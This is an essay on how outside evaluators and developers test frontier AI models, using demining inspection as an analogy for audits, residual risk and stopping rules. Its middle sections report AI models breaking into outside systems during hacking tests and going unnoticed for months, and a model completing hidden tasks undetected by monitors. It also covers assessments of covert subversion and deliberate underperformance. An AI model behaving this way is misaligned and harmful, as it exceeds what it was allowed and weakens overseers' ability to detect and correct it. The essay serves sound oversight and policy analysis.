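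In its largest published inspection of Anthropic so far, METR examined whether AI is speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

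METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was mainly an audit, because METR was reinterpreting evidence that Anthropic had collected. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but it questioned a claim that a capability was absent, because it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

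Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. An evaluator who had only rerun Anthropic's tests would not have discovered that the company was more confident in public than in private.

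Readers cannot check METR's own work in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. The chair of a British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

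Anthropic may have a good reason to restrict access to this evidence, since evidence about how to speed up AI research could speed up a race that the company says it wants to slow. But readers who doubt METR then need Anthropic's permission to look at the same evidence, whereas anyone who doubts a demining inspector can, at least in principle, send another inspector to the same field.

METR has also done work closer to a second search. It reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

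### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outsiders to work inside the company. They will look at safeguards and at alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of these organizations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce gives its own account in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, as does Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

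| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | New search or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Some unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, talks with researchers | Both |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Model internals | New search, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
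| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records | Mostly new search |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Mostly audit |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. Three are claims of absence: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, and that models have not attempted it during internal use. The fourth is that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. The value of the monitoring records depends on how probable detection is.

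METR's plan for the training run has the same statistical problem as a minefield inspection, which is that a random sample is likely to miss rare failures. If a run leaves ten million transcripts and the model does something alarming in five of them, someone who reads a random 100,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. METR will therefore need to search where trouble is more likely, as GICHD advised inspectors to do, and under the agreement it can set its own priorities within the run. It can also run elicitation experiments, which try to provoke the behaviour and have no real equivalent in demining.

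Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that level of access in September, and both Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) note that the pilot falls short of it.

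The publication rules limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. The restriction on what employees say mostly affects audits, because employees are often the best source on how a company ran a test.

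Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It reports its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish results about internal models, so the public would not know if Transluce found that a test had missed something in one of them.

### What outside inspection adds to an inability argument

OpenAI's four assessments cover how models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour, not whether a model can help somebody build a weapon or break into a network. METR's work at Anthropic did cover a dangerous capability, the ability to speed up AI research. But Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a leading weapons specialist had not been independently reviewed when it was published. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, which could provide that review.

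In biology, a developer should probably pay for both outside testing and an audit. Outsiders who rerun the same question sets will mostly confirm the scores, but new experts with their own scenarios might get more out of the model than Anthropic's panel did. An audit could show whether the developer dropped an inconvenient test or changed the pass mark after seeing the results, which no new test would reveal.

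A developer's good record should also count for less than a demining team's. IMAS 09.20 let proven teams earn lighter inspections but allowed the authorities to tighten them again when a team introduced new and unproven equipment. Every new frontier model is unproven in the same way. A developer that assessed its last five models correctly has shown that its staff are competent, but its old tests may not work on the sixth.

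Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that evaluators like METR can restrain a company at all. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's public disagreement about the warning threshold suggests that these ties have not silenced it. Inspectors are not always separate in demining either. In Country A, the organisation that cleared the land also carried out the "external" inspection, while government monitors watched.

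The objection about authority is harder to answer. If inspection works mainly by making people careful, failing it must have unpleasant consequences. A demining team that fails may have to clear the land again. METR can publish its disagreement and describe what Anthropic removed, which may embarrass the company, but it cannot make Anthropic repeat a test or delay a release.

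## What is found after release

Use is the last test of a claim that something is absent, and usually the largest. Users of a popular AI model will probably try more prompts in a week than its evaluators did before release. Similarly, an inspector may search a tenth of a cleared minefield before handover, but the farmer then ploughs all of it. Nobody designs this test, though, and a farmer who hits a missed mine may lose a leg.

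### Why hazards remain after honest work

Keeley blamed residual risk on poor mapping, poor clearance and deeply buried items. The 2021 technical note *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* adds two causes, ordnance that the equipment cannot detect and landslides that move ordnance. Each cause has a fairly close counterpart in AI.

| Why ordnance remains | AI counterpart | Would a careful repeat of the same search find it? |
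|---|---|---|
| Poor mapping | A route to harm that the developer never listed | No |
| Poor clearance | Weak testing | Probably |
| Too deep, or invisible to the detector | An ability that only further training reveals | No |
| Ground that moves | Tools added after the tests | Only after the change |

According to the technical note, ordnance turns up in places that nobody had reported, sometimes because surveyors had not consulted women, children or marginalised groups. A boy who herds goats may know a hillside better than the village head does. Similarly, a developer that asks only software experts how its model could help attackers may never hear about help-desk fraud.

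Tests can be weak for ordinary reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. That may be right, but many users do both in ordinary use.

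Whether a deeply buried explosive found after clearance counts as a mistake depends on how deep the deminers promised to clear. *The Challenge of Long-term Risk Management in Mine Action* (Robert White, 2017) gives the standard clearance depths for cluster munitions as 20 centimetres in Cambodia, 25 in Laos and 30 in Vietnam. A bomblet found at 28 centimetres therefore means that clearance failed in Vietnam, but not in Cambodia, where the deminers only claimed to have cleared to 20. Similarly, a capability that appears only after further training refutes a claim that covered users who can train the model, but not a narrower claim that excluded them.

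A hazard can also become dangerous without moving or changing. *Residual Risk Management* (2020), another technical note, explains that an explosive item poses a risk only where somebody does something that could set it off. A bomb two metres under a rice paddy may lie harmlessly for fifty years until a builder drives a pile into it. Similarly, a model's knowledge of how to attack a network may matter little until someone connects the model to a command line.

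### From clearance to answering reports

A country with mines eventually stops searching for them and relies on people to report them. Small police, army or civil defence teams that deal with single items replace the survey and clearance of large areas. Countries make this change at different times, but always because further searching finds less and less. Returning to a cleared site for a few scattered items is also expensive. White writes that it would roughly double the cost of logistics and support.

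*All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* treats this service as part of the effort, so a country that has not worked out who will deal with items found after the search ends has not made all reasonable effort, however well its deminers worked. The service does not clear the mines that deminers already know about, but the decision to stop searching depends on it. Leaving a few unknown items in the ground is reasonable if a farmer who finds one can call a team that will come quickly and has the old clearance records. If nobody would come, the country should have searched for longer.

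Croatia shows how such a service can work. If somebody finds a mine in an area recorded as cleared, the police inform the mine action centre. The centre then considers, based partly on how deep the mine was, whether to mark the area as suspected again and whether the interior ministry should investigate. If the mine is outside every recorded area, the police handle it themselves and look for witnesses who know about the surrounding land. If they find no evidence of more ordnance nearby, they destroy the item and take no further action. Croatia already used this second procedure for ordnance from the Second World War.

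A service with limited money also has to decide which dangers deserve attention first. White proposes a score that gives extra weight to severity:

> score = likelihood × impact + impact

The score is likelihood times impact, plus the impact again, with both rated from 1 to 5. A score of 7 or less is broadly acceptable, and 15 or more is unacceptable. A very unlikely disaster (likelihood 1, impact 5) scores 10, compared with 5 by simple multiplication. For large aircraft bombs, White suggests adding the impact twice, which raises the disaster's score to 15 but gives a frequent nuisance (likelihood 5, impact 1) only 7. The weights are a matter of judgement, but a similar rule would suit an AI company, since a thousand complaints about rude answers should not take priority over one credible report of help with a virus.

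Developers who host their own models can run a service like Croatia's, because they can monitor use, take reports and change or withdraw the model. Detecting a problem is harder for them than responding quickly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed an access path that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

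A developer who publishes a model's weights can receive reports but cannot act on them in this way. The technical note's reasoning implies that such a developer has less excuse for stopping its tests early.

### What a quiet period shows

On 15 October 2026, the Afghan authorities declared Bamiyan the country's first province free of landmines and explosive remnants. Xinhua's *Afghanistan declares first province free of landmines, explosive remnants* (2026) reports that deminers had cleared nearly 85 square kilometres there over 36 years. In that time, about 262 incidents in the province killed or injured 330 people, most of them children. Unlike Croatia's declaration, Bamiyan's as reported isn't limited to "known" contamination, so a single shell at any depth would contradict it.

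Less than two months have passed, which is too soon for an absence of accidents to mean much. The historical average is about seven incidents a year. If that rate had continued, the chance of five months without an incident would be only 5 per cent, so a gap that long would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. But it had presumably fallen long before the declaration. If Bamiyan had been down to one incident every two years, it would take six years without an incident to show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen further.

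Even when the accident rate is low, you can't tell from it how many mines are left. Suppose 100 mines remain in remote pasture, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing an accident. That gives one accident every ten years on average. Ten mines in busier fields, each with a one in 100 chance, would give the same rate. The two rates would stay the same until somebody built a road across the pasture and more people came near the mines there.

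The number of reported finds has the opposite problem, because it can rise when things are getting better. In Quang Tri, a heavily contaminated province of Vietnam, military disposal teams answered more than 400 emergency requests in 2019. *Residual Risk Management* says that the number of tasks had grown dramatically as the teams became more capable. Residents who see a team at work often tell it about other items. Just as a country that does few inspections will find little, a province with no such team might report far fewer finds and be no safer.

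Someone who finds a dangerous capability in an AI model may also have a reason to keep quiet. A criminal who discovers that a model can write working exploits wants to keep using it, whereas a farmer who finds an unexploded shell wants it removed. A lack of user reports is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a field, unless the developer also searches its own records of how people use the model.

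### Models that did better than their assessments

There seem to be few clear examples from 2025 and 2026 of a released model doing something its developer had said it could not do. One reason may be that developers of the most capable models make fewer claims that someone could refute. Anthropic, for example, already assumes that its strongest models might help with known biological weapons, so evidence that they can would not contradict it. Two cases from 2026 come close to directly contradicting a developer's claim.

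One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot said was behind the leading closed models, based on a test of exploiting flaws in individual programs. About a month after the weights became public, the UK AI Security Institute found the model level with Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks. Moonshot may have been right about exploits, but anyone who took its statement to cover cyberattacks in general would have underestimated the model.

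The other case is Anthropic's claim in August that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1, again on the ground that it saw no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR questioned the August claim after that release.

METR also examined Mythos 5.1 before release. It had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic researcher. It concluded, in a passage Anthropic reprints, that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks but was likely to speed up researchers noticeably. METR did not try to estimate the size of the speedup at that point. Its estimate of a factor of about two came after the release, from its longer study of the company, which was still continuing. The two findings are compatible, but the threshold concerns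 the size of the speedup, which METR estimated only in the longer study.

### Anthropic's revised risk rating

The best documented revision of 2026 concerns models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The August Risk Report raised the company's rating to "low".

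In between, Anthropic's models broke into other people's systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected. It reports three break-ins, the earliest in April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and disclosed the incidents a week later.

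Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5, one of the models involved, was very good at hacking, so the break-ins did not refute a claim of inability. They did cast doubt on how quickly the company would notice misbehaviour. The rating depended partly on Anthropic not having seen anything worse, and three months of unnoticed break-ins are new evidence about the probability of detection. The Next Web nevertheless writes that Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty and not new evidence, and Anthropic did say that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that Anthropic had argued its monitoring would reveal serious misalignment, yet found these incidents only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

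The review also missed an incident because its scope was too narrow. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company eventually scanned roughly 3,400 times as many transcripts as in its first search.

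The argument behind the rating does rely partly on a claim about ability, because Anthropic holds that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do from its monitoring. Mowshowitz notes that, by the report's own account, many of its other claims would fail without this one. In September, Mythos 5.1 became the first model to beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of this skill. On one test, it completed hidden tasks unnoticed in up to 22 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for Mythos Preview against the weaker monitor in use when that model was released. Anthropic did not think this significantly weakened its claim, partly because it had since improved the monitor, and it kept the rating at "low".

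The August report also lowered Anthropic's confidence in a judgement about ability, for an unrelated reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of an internal model, according to which the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". An earlier claim that a model lacks a capability can therefore weaken even if nobody finds the capability, because the tests no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Developers who have doubts before release can still wait, as OpenAI did that month when it was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

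### When to reopen a claim

A safety case should name in advance the events that would make the developer test again. At a minimum, the list should probably include these:

- Somebody shows that the model can do what the claim ruled out. One confirmed success is enough, and the developer should also test related abilities and related models, as Croatian police ask about the ground around a mine.
- A search method turns out to have missed something it should have found. This affects every claim that relied on the method, much as a faulty detector casts doubt on every field where deminers used it.
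- New software, tools or training methods raise the model's score on the original tests.
- The users change, because the developer relaxes its safeguards, widens access or loses the weights to a thief.
- The developer revises its verdict on another model that it had used as a comparison.
- A harder test separates models that had looked equal on the old ones.
- The claim reaches its expiry date.

A change in how a model is used is easy to overlook because someone other than the developer may make it. In Germany, a landowner who plans to build must first check whether the ground contains ordnance, and the state's disposal service supplies records and advice. A company that connects a model to laboratory equipment could similarly be required to test the combination, and the developer could supply its earlier results.

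Expiry dates are simple to enforce, but they can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months. The company once finished three days late because it was still improving its elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This was a sensible trade in 2024, though six months is a long time when a model can be seven months ahead of the trend. The early policy also called for a sixfold margin to allow for further scaling, but Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. A developer who can't say how long a claim will stay true needs to rely more on the other events in the list. Anthropic's May 2026 revision changed how it handles updates on individual models between its regular reports.

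When a claim about a hosted model is reopened, the developer can add safeguards, narrow access or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the developer can warn people, help software companies repair flaws the model can exploit, and hold back its next model, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

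## Deciding when a search has been thorough enough

An evaluator can always try another prompt, just as a deminer can always search a field again. Neither can reach certainty, so someone has to decide when to stop. Under the UN's standards, deminers may stop once they have made "all reasonable effort". Some specialists would prefer a number, such as a risk of one in a million, or the point at which another search costs more than it saves.

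### All reasonable effort

The UN defines "all reasonable effort" as a minimum, which deminers have met when committing more resources would be "unreasonable in relation to the results expected". The national mine action authority, the government body that regulates demining, decides what counts as unreasonable after consulting operators, local officials and communities. The organisation that clears the land, perhaps for a fixed price, doesn't set its own standard.

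*All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* includes example criteria. An authority might let surveyors cancel land that people have cultivated to a depth of 10 centimetres for three years, if the owner and two other informants confirm this. It might let a team reduce land after deminers have searched a quarter of it by hand or one dog has covered all of it.

If ten mines are scattered across a field, searching a quarter of it will probably turn up at least one, but the same search will probably miss a single mine. So an authority can't sensibly set the criteria for a thorough enough search without knowing how armies laid mines in that area.

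Authorities may leave land unsearched because of fighting nearby or because the government doesn't control it. Difficult terrain and complicated devices may delay a search, but they are not valid reasons to stop. By that standard, an AI developer could not skip a test just because it was hard to build.

Sometimes the people searching have to judge when they have done enough. HALO, MAG and NPA's *Cluster Munition Remnants Survey* (2019) describes how these three demining charities look for unexploded bomblets in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam. Their teams hold village meetings when most people are free, and sometimes meet different groups separately. The meetings have no time limit, and a team ends one only when it is confident it has what it needs. By contrast, METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator with a fixed period of access has to stop when that period ends, even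 if the last day's work produced the best results.

Whoever decides to stop searching has to leave records that an outsider can audit. These include training records, equipment tests, notes of meetings and a log of the main decisions with the evidence for each. The records protect deminers who followed the standard if someone later finds a mine, and they show whether the standard works. The technical note describes a fictional country, based on real cases, where deminers had found no mines in over 60 per cent of the areas they had cleared. Managers thought this was natural because the mines there were few and scattered, but the authority decided that the surveys were at fault and began trials of drones and new machines.

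### Whether effort is the right thing to measure

Safety engineers often require a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law, this means reducing the risk until any further reduction would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to its benefit. UNMAS's *Risk Management in Mine Action* (2019) treats all reasonable effort as consistent with ALARP.

One objection is that "all reasonable effort" measures what deminers did, not how safe the land is. UNMAS's standard implies that any remaining risk is tolerable once deminers have made the effort. Taken literally, the standard would make a field where the farmer has a one in 1,000 chance of dying each year as tolerable as one where the chance is one in a million, provided both teams followed the rules.

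An authority can also change how thorough a search has to be. In the fictional country, deminers were slow to release land contaminated with unexploded shells, so the authority reviewed its standard and reduced the depth they had to search to. The technical note presents this as good practice, and it may have been if nearly all the shells were close to the surface. But the change would have sped up the work just as much if there had been shells further down.

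The best reply is that anyone with the records can check the effort, while the remaining risk can't be observed. Effort can also be good evidence of safety if somebody has measured what it achieves. If deminers following a certain procedure find 99 per cent of test mines of the local type at the required depth, proof that a team followed that procedure is evidence of the field's safety. UNMAS also requires further measures if the people affected don't find the remaining risk tolerable.

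This reply works only if the authority based its criteria on such measurements, which seems uncommon. GICHD's *Quantifying residual risk in land release* (2025) describes assessments of residual risk as still mostly qualitative and subjective. GICHD therefore invited proposals for mathematical models that might help define "all reasonable effort".

### Keeley's fade-out distance

When deminers find a bomblet, they search outward for an agreed distance, called the fade-out, and stop if they find nothing more. *The Journal of ERW and Mine Action Issue 15.3* (2011) recommends basing this distance on operational experience. Keeley would calculate it from the finds. Demining programmes often record where each item lay, so an analyst can calculate the average distance between items and the standard deviation, which measures how much those distances vary. The fade-out is then the average plus six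 standard deviations. Keeley applies this method to a dense pattern of finds and a more spread-out one, and calculates a separate fade-out for each.

Figures from Laos show what this would mean in practice. Evans (2015), in *Observations on Cluster Strike Patterns in Laos*, estimates the footprints of ten strikes, meaning the patches of ground on which the bomblets fell. The densest had one unexploded bomblet for every 33.5 square metres, and the sparsest one for every 270. If the bomblets lay at random within each footprint, Keeley's method would work out like this:

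| | Densest footprint | Sparsest footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest bomblet | 2.9 m | 8.2 m |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 m | 4.3 m |
| Keeley's fade-out | 12 m | 34 m |

Deminers at one of these sites used a fade-out of 50 metres, so Keeley's method would have saved them a lot of searching.

These figures use the distance from each bomblet to its nearest neighbour. Keeley writes of the distances between "any two" items, but he can't quite mean that. In a square field with 100-metre sides, two random points are 52 metres apart on average, with a standard deviation of 25, so the fade-out would be about 200 metres, and it would grow with the size of the field.

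Keeley chose six standard deviations to bring the chance of an item lying further out below one in a million. If the distances followed a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), only about one in a billion would be that far above the average, and 4.75 standard deviations would be enough for one in a million. But distances between neighbours don't follow a bell curve. For items scattered at random, with an average area A for each item, the chance that the nearest neighbour is more than r away is

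> e^(−πr²/A)

If A is 270 square metres and r is 34 metres, this is about one in 700,000. Six standard deviations is therefore roughly right for random scatter, though not for the reason Keeley gives.

Real strikes are less tidy, and according to Evans, most contaminated areas in Laos come from several overlapping ones. Pilots also reported that the most common types of bomblet drifted outward as they fell, so they landed in a ring with few in the middle. Farmers and scrap collectors have since moved many of the bomblets. At a site near the village of Kongtayoun, four separate footprints covered only 22.6 per cent of the ground that deminers cleared. Keeley's method would give those footprints fade-outs of 14 to 27 metres, and a team that had found only one footprint might stop before it reached the next. Without knowing the shape of the distribution, statisticians can guarantee only that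 at most one distance in 37 is more than six standard deviations above the average.

Keeley wants researchers to check the method against records of past finds. They could calculate the fade-out from the first half of the finds at each site, then count how many later finds lay beyond it. Evans suggests that strikes in remote, uncultivated jungle would show the original patterns most clearly.

Keeley borrows the figure of one in a million from industries where it is a yearly risk to a person. His method estimates how often the next item lies beyond a line. Even an accurate estimate would not be a farmer's risk of death, because the farmer would also have to go there and set the item off. Suppose that a farmer with a bomblet in the field has a one in 100 chance of dying from it each year. A one in 10,000 chance that the bomblet is there would then meet the one in a million target.

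In the sparsest footprint, that more lenient standard would shorten the fade-out from 34 metres to 28. Searching the extra six metres makes missing a bomblet nearly seventy times less likely, if the bomblets lie at random. So the exact number of standard deviations matters far less than whether another strike begins 60 metres away.

Keeley acknowledges that the method doesn't work where soldiers left one or two mines to harass people, because there are too few distances to analyse. In those cases, he would find out why people want to use the land and plan the clearance around that use. AI evaluators have a similar difficulty because nobody has a good way to measure the distance between capabilities.

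### A casualty target for Laos

Keeley also applies the one-in-a-million figure to whole countries. Laos has just under eight million people, so the target would be about 8 casualties a year. In 2023 it had 47, nearly six times as many. Keeley then counts only the population of the seven provinces where casualties occurred, which lowers the target to 3. From these figures he argues that donors should keep paying for clearance in Laos, and he suggests directing money to the provinces with the highest risk per person.

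This target has a great advantage over "all reasonable effort" because it measures whether people get hurt, but it is a rough measure. Casualties include the injured, while one in a million is usually a risk of death. Choosing provinces by where accidents happened in a single year leaves out any that avoided accidents that year only by luck. The total also varies by chance. A country that averages 8 casualties a year could easily have 4 one year and 13 the next, so it would take several years to tell whether Laos had reached the target.

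A national average can also hide a large risk to a few people. If all 8 casualties were among 100,000 farmers, each farmer's risk would be 80 in a million.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers risks below one in a million a year broadly acceptable, but it will tolerate risks to the public of up to about one in 10,000 a year if they are as low as reasonably practicable. Laos's average of about six in a million is well within that range, so Keeley's case for more funding depends on his choice of target. His case would be stronger if he showed that more clearance could still prevent casualties at a reasonable cost.

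### When another search is worth its cost

The general rule is to keep searching as long as the harm that the next search is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. For an AI model, the value of another search is

> chance that the capability remains × chance that the search finds it × harm prevented by finding it

Suppose there is a 2.4 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability that earlier tests missed, and that releasing a model with this capability would cause 1,000 units of harm. If a further search would find the capability half the time when it is present, the search is worth 0.024 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 12 units. If it costs 5 units, the developer should run it.

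If the search finds nothing, the chance that the capability remains falls to 1.2 per cent. A second run is worth about 6 units and a third about 3, so if each run costs 5 units, the developer should stop after the second. This assumes that each run has an independent chance of finding the capability. If every run misses the same half of such capabilities, a second run is worth nothing.

False alarms also reduce the value of a search. If a search wrongly flags one harmless model in ten, and each resulting delay loses 100 units of value, the expected loss is nearly 10 units. A search that seemed to be worth 12 units is then worth about 2.

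In *Applying the FAIR Model to Quantify Residual Risk in Humanitarian Land Release*, Valentine and Hartung (2025) do this kind of calculation in dollars. Their paper won a prize in GICHD's (2025) competition for such models. They estimate how often people will come across an explosive item, how likely it is to go off, and how much is lost if it does. In one example, clearing a low-priority area would cost $500,000 and prevent about one injury every 20 years. At $100,000 for a serious injury, clearance would save $5,000 a year and take a century to pay for itself.

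They also imagine a country that has dealt with all its known minefields but still expects one casualty every two years, a loss of $250,000 a year. They consider a permanent disposal team costing $1 million a year and a smaller one costing $300,000. By their own rule, even the smaller team would be too expensive, because it could save at most $250,000 a year.

These results depend heavily on the value placed on a life. Valentine and Hartung cite a survey of Cambodian villagers that implied about $400,000. Counting only lost income would give about $2,000, which would make hardly any clearance worthwhile. They acknowledge that a community may find one missed mine unacceptable, however unlikely it is, and that a state's treaty obligations still apply.

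The same problem is worse for AI, because estimates of the possible harm differ by far more than a factor of 200. If the harm were 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the search in the example would be worth 1,200 units, and almost any affordable test would be worth running. Cost is therefore rarely a good reason to stop searching when the harm could be catastrophic. Evaluators should stop repeating a method when it is unlikely to find anything new, and switch to one that might.

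### A stopping rule for AI evaluators

An AI version of "all reasonable effort" could begin with a minimum level of elicitation, fixed before testing starts. For a hacking evaluation, the minimum might be a model without refusals, the best available tools, further training on solved exercises of the same kind, and 200 hours of work by people experienced in this work. Evaluators could then measure how well this effort finds abilities by trying it on models with planted ones. Without that step, the minimum would be open to the same objection as "all reasonable effort".

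Meeting the minimum isn't enough if the model's scores are still rising, so evaluators should also plot the scores against effort to see whether they have levelled off. The table shows invented scores for two models on the same exercises.

| Tokens per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% | 12% |
| 2 million | 19% | 18% |
| 4 million | 25% | 24% |
| 8 million | 28% | 30% |
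| 16 million | 29% | 36% |

Model A has nearly levelled off, while Model B gains six points each time the token budget doubles. On an ordinary graph, Model B's curve would also appear to flatten, because its first six-point gain took one million extra tokens and its last took eight million. Evaluators should therefore space the horizontal axis by doublings, since attackers with a bigger budget may well have ten times as much. A test with one fixed budget, such as Anthropic's RNA-design test of Mythos 5.1 with its two-hour limit, gives only one point on such a curve.

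A curve that has levelled off can still mislead evaluators in at least two ways. First, if a model scores about 30 per cent on only 50 exercises, luck alone often moves the result by six points, so evaluators could not reliably tell Model A from Model B. They would need several hundred exercises, or many repeated attempts at the same ones. Second, each curve covers only one method, so evaluators need a separate curve for each. A flat curve for prompting is a reason to try training.

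A model that scores zero at every level of effort also produces a flat line, but the exercises may just be too hard to show progress. Evaluators can divide each exercise into steps and record how far the model gets. If it completes two steps out of ten with a small budget and six with a large one, its performance is improving with budget, even though it has not finished an exercise.

The developer also needs a margin for better tools and methods after release. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, and the developer expects a year's improvements to raise scores as much as three doublings of effort would. Model A might rise from 29 per cent to about 32, still well below the threshold, while Model B would reach 54 and cross it. To estimate the margin, the developer could test a year-old model with today's software and see how much its score has risen since its release.

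Finally, a developer needs a rule for unclear results, because without one it may be tempted to keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose Model B's projected score were 48 per cent, with a margin of error of six points. The developer could allow a fixed amount of extra testing and, if that didn't settle the matter, treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Deminers treat suspected land in much the same way, and Anthropic followed this principle with Claude Opus 4.

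### What companies and the EU require

Company frameworks contain parts of such a standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for tests that approximate what the imagined attacker could get out of a model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolding. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required evidence that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results, and an informal forecast of how much scores might improve before the next full round of tests. Anthropic has since shifted its attention from thresholds to overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model can reach a critical level between rounds of tests.

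These are sensible aims, but none of the three documents specifies a number of hours, tokens or training runs, or defines when a score has levelled off, so an outsider could not use them to show that a company had stopped searching too soon.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, guard against models that underperform on purpose, and match the skill of realistic attackers. It suggests 20 business days as a guide to how long evaluators need for most risks. Companies must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the tests. However, "state of the art" depends on what other companies do, so if they all test too little, each can still meet that standard.

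The code also lets companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they have to justify those criteria to the EU's AI Office. The equivalent in demining would be a clearance company drafting the national standard and sending it to the authority for comment.

It matters who sets the standard because a company doesn't bear all of the harm. In the example where another search is worth 12 units, a company that expected to bear a tenth of the harm would gain only 1.2 units from it. If the search cost 5 units, the company would stop even if it were careful and honest, although society would be better off if it continued. A regulator or a government institute would have less reason to stop early.

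Regulators would have trouble keeping a detailed list of elicitation methods up to date because the methods change quickly. They could instead require a result, such as finding the planted ability in each of 59 locked copies of the model, and let companies choose how to achieve it.

### Whether companies will make high-assurance cases

A high-assurance safety case would show, in a form outsiders could audit, that the chance of catastrophe is very small, perhaps a fraction of one per cent. Some people in AI safety doubt that companies will ever make one for systems that surpass the best human experts, at least if such systems arrive within a few years.

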